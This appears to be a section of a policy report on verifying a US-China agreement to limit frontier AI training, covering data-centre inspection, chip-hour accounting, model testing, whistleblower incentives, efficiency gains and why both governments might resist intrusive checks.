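Inspection is the most familiar method and needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would compare the racks with a declaration, check how the machines are connected and perhaps leave sealed cameras behind.

Scher and Thiergart think inspection would be much harder where AI data centres are inside military installations or share space with other computing. Military-civil fusion encourages this sharing. If a state-owned data centre rents half its chips to an app developer and half to a weapons institute, inspectors need to see both halves, since a forbidden run could be in either. If Beijing closed the second half to them, inspecting the first would do little to show that China was complying.

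The civil nuclear inspections China already accepts are only a partial guide to checking its restraint on AI. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes inspections that confirm a civilian programme has stayed civilian from those that check whether rival states are respecting an arms limit. AI researchers often borrow from both without separating them. A country can list its civilian reactors and let inspectors visit only those, but a limit on training runs has to cover every large group of chips, including the military's.

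A strong legal right to inspect may not be enough either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Governments may fear a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. In 1963 the United States asked for seven inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Negotiators on AI could likewise leave out military data centres.

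### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips have been used. A data centre would keep a log of its work. The inspectors would re-run a sample of that work on machines that both sides trust, and then add up the hours. Meters on the power supply could help reveal whether the chips had done more work than the log shows.

Classified customers could defeat this. A data centre with 20,000 chips provides 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its operator might account for five-sixths of them but say that the other 7.2 million went to a customer it can't name. That is about a tenth of what the forbidden run requires, so one such centre is little cause for concern. Ten of them would have 72 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the whole run. Spreading a run over ten sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect the technique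 to improve and think it may force inspectors to monitor fairly small sites.

Other proposals would reduce what inspectors need to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that a foreign checker could later confirm that no undeclared work had run there. Another proposal would limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups could still answer users' questions but could not train a large model together. This might suit military customers better, because inspectors would not have to read any code or data.

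A rule specifically about military use would require far more monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how a state could use nominally civilian chips for forbidden military work. To rule this out, a checker might have to monitor all civilian computing through secure devices attached to ordinary chips. The devices could perhaps block training on dangerous biological data. The paper also speculates that they might detect that they were operating a military drone and lock themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Any attempt to verify the Shenzhen understanding about human involvement in military decisions would probably face the same obstacles.

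Most of this equipment is unfinished. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. A pause that began today would therefore probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, makes this point in a LessWrong post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026). An idle data centre is easy to check, but a shutdown would also stop the chatbots, factory software and military tools that run there. Both governments would find that much harder to accept than a ban on new training.

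### Testing the models

Outsiders can already test China's open-weight models without permission, as American evaluators did when they measured GLM-5.3's hacking skills. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, foreign governments would lose one of their best sources of information about Chinese AI. Restricting open release could therefore make the public safer but also make China's other promises harder to check.

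Testing one model doesn't show whether a better one exists. Baker and colleagues warn that checks of public products would miss a model that a state used privately for disinformation, cyberattacks or risky research. A company might also recognise the testers and give them a tamer version. Tests of the public version would miss any copy altered for the PLA.

Secure hardware could let a foreign tester examine an unreleased model without being able to steal it. The tester would need proof that the model being examined was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. Beijing would also have to disclose that the model existed, which may be the fact it most wants to hide if the model is military.

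### People who know

Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready. Their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Suppose 200 people know of a forbidden run. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling foreign inspectors, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If strict laws and careful selection reduce each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one tells falls to 18 percent.

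Chinese law is a strong reason to favour the lower figure. Passing state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence, or death in the gravest cases, and in 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to include other documents and data that concern national security. An engineer who does commercial work may know little that is secret, but would be bound by these laws when working for a classified customer. Fusion puts more engineers in that position, and the travel limits on AI researchers also make checking harder.

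*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests large rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. American financial regulators already pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties they collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would be a stronger incentive to report AI violations if the agreement included an exception to China's secrecy laws and Xi publicly told officials to report violations. Even then, an engineer might wonder how long the exception would last. Inspectors could also interview researchers directly, as the chemical weapons treaty allows, but researchers would be unlikely to speak candidly if a minder from the security services were present.

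### When less computing is enough

All the methods that depend on chips and buildings get weaker as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better techniques cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25, and 10,000 chips could train it in about a month. China could then stay within the limit and still build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

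Negotiators could lower the limit, but they would then have to find smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ceiling of 10^24 operations. At the rate assumed above, 1,000 chips could reach that ceiling in 29 days, and a site of that size is hard to tell from a hospital or hotel in satellite images. Some new abilities may not need a new training run. Daley notes that a reasoning model can do more if it gets more computing time for each question.

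Governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Scher cites a study of the techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of those techniques took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and no known method could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them at a scale that others are more likely to notice. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough that interviews could be a useful check unless AI systems take over most of the research.

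### Why both governments would resist

Inspectors who can confirm that a training run stayed within the limit can also learn a lot more about a country. Daley lists how quickly it could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. An enemy could use this information to choose targets in a crisis. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general, because a state must be open enough to show that it is complying but not so open that it endangers itself.

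Chinese officials have long made this objection about nuclear weapons, arguing that a smaller force is safer when rivals don't know its details. During the test-ban negotiations, China resisted letting countries use their own intelligence to trigger inspections and wanted approval to be difficult. Under the final text, at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve an inspection. Beijing could make a similar argument about AI, with some justification. It is behind in chips, and its army shares suppliers, universities and models with civilian industry, so an inspector at a large Chinese data centre might well see something military.

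The United States would object too. Its leading companies also serve the Pentagon, and few of them would welcome Chinese officials near their unreleased models. The United States rejected biological inspections in 2001. Vice President JD Vance also said he didn't know whether the country would ever pause frontier development, partly because China might not, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

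*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that a general agreement on AI is unlikely to work because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. But it argues that an agreement about superintelligence could succeed even if the balance between openness and secrecy was far from ideal. This seems right if both governments fear the technology itself, because each would then tolerate some exposure to avoid a disaster, whereas a government that mainly feared falling behind would not.

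Better monitoring could make agreement harder. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to release less data, the missing data leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. To slow this cycle, Daley wants systems that let the inspected country see exactly what the inspectors collected and kept.

Separating frontier training from other military computing would also make inspection easier. The 2025 draft treaty would gather covered chips into declared data centres, apart from other computing. China could move its frontier training into a few such centres, give inspectors full access to them, and keep the army's radar analysis and office software on smaller machines elsewhere. Inspectors would still need assurance that the other sites were too small for a forbidden run, but they could check much of this by counting chips,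 without learning what the chips did. Beijing would have to give up some of the sharing that fusion promotes, and both governments would have to stop training the most advanced military AI or do it in front of inspectors.

The two countries could start testing such arrangements before they agree on a limit. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. On 24 November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for joint work on methods that both sides could trust. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others and that any practical arrangement would need further testing with companies and the authorities.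 A first trial could use one civilian data centre in each country and a harmless training run, so that neither military would have to reveal anything.
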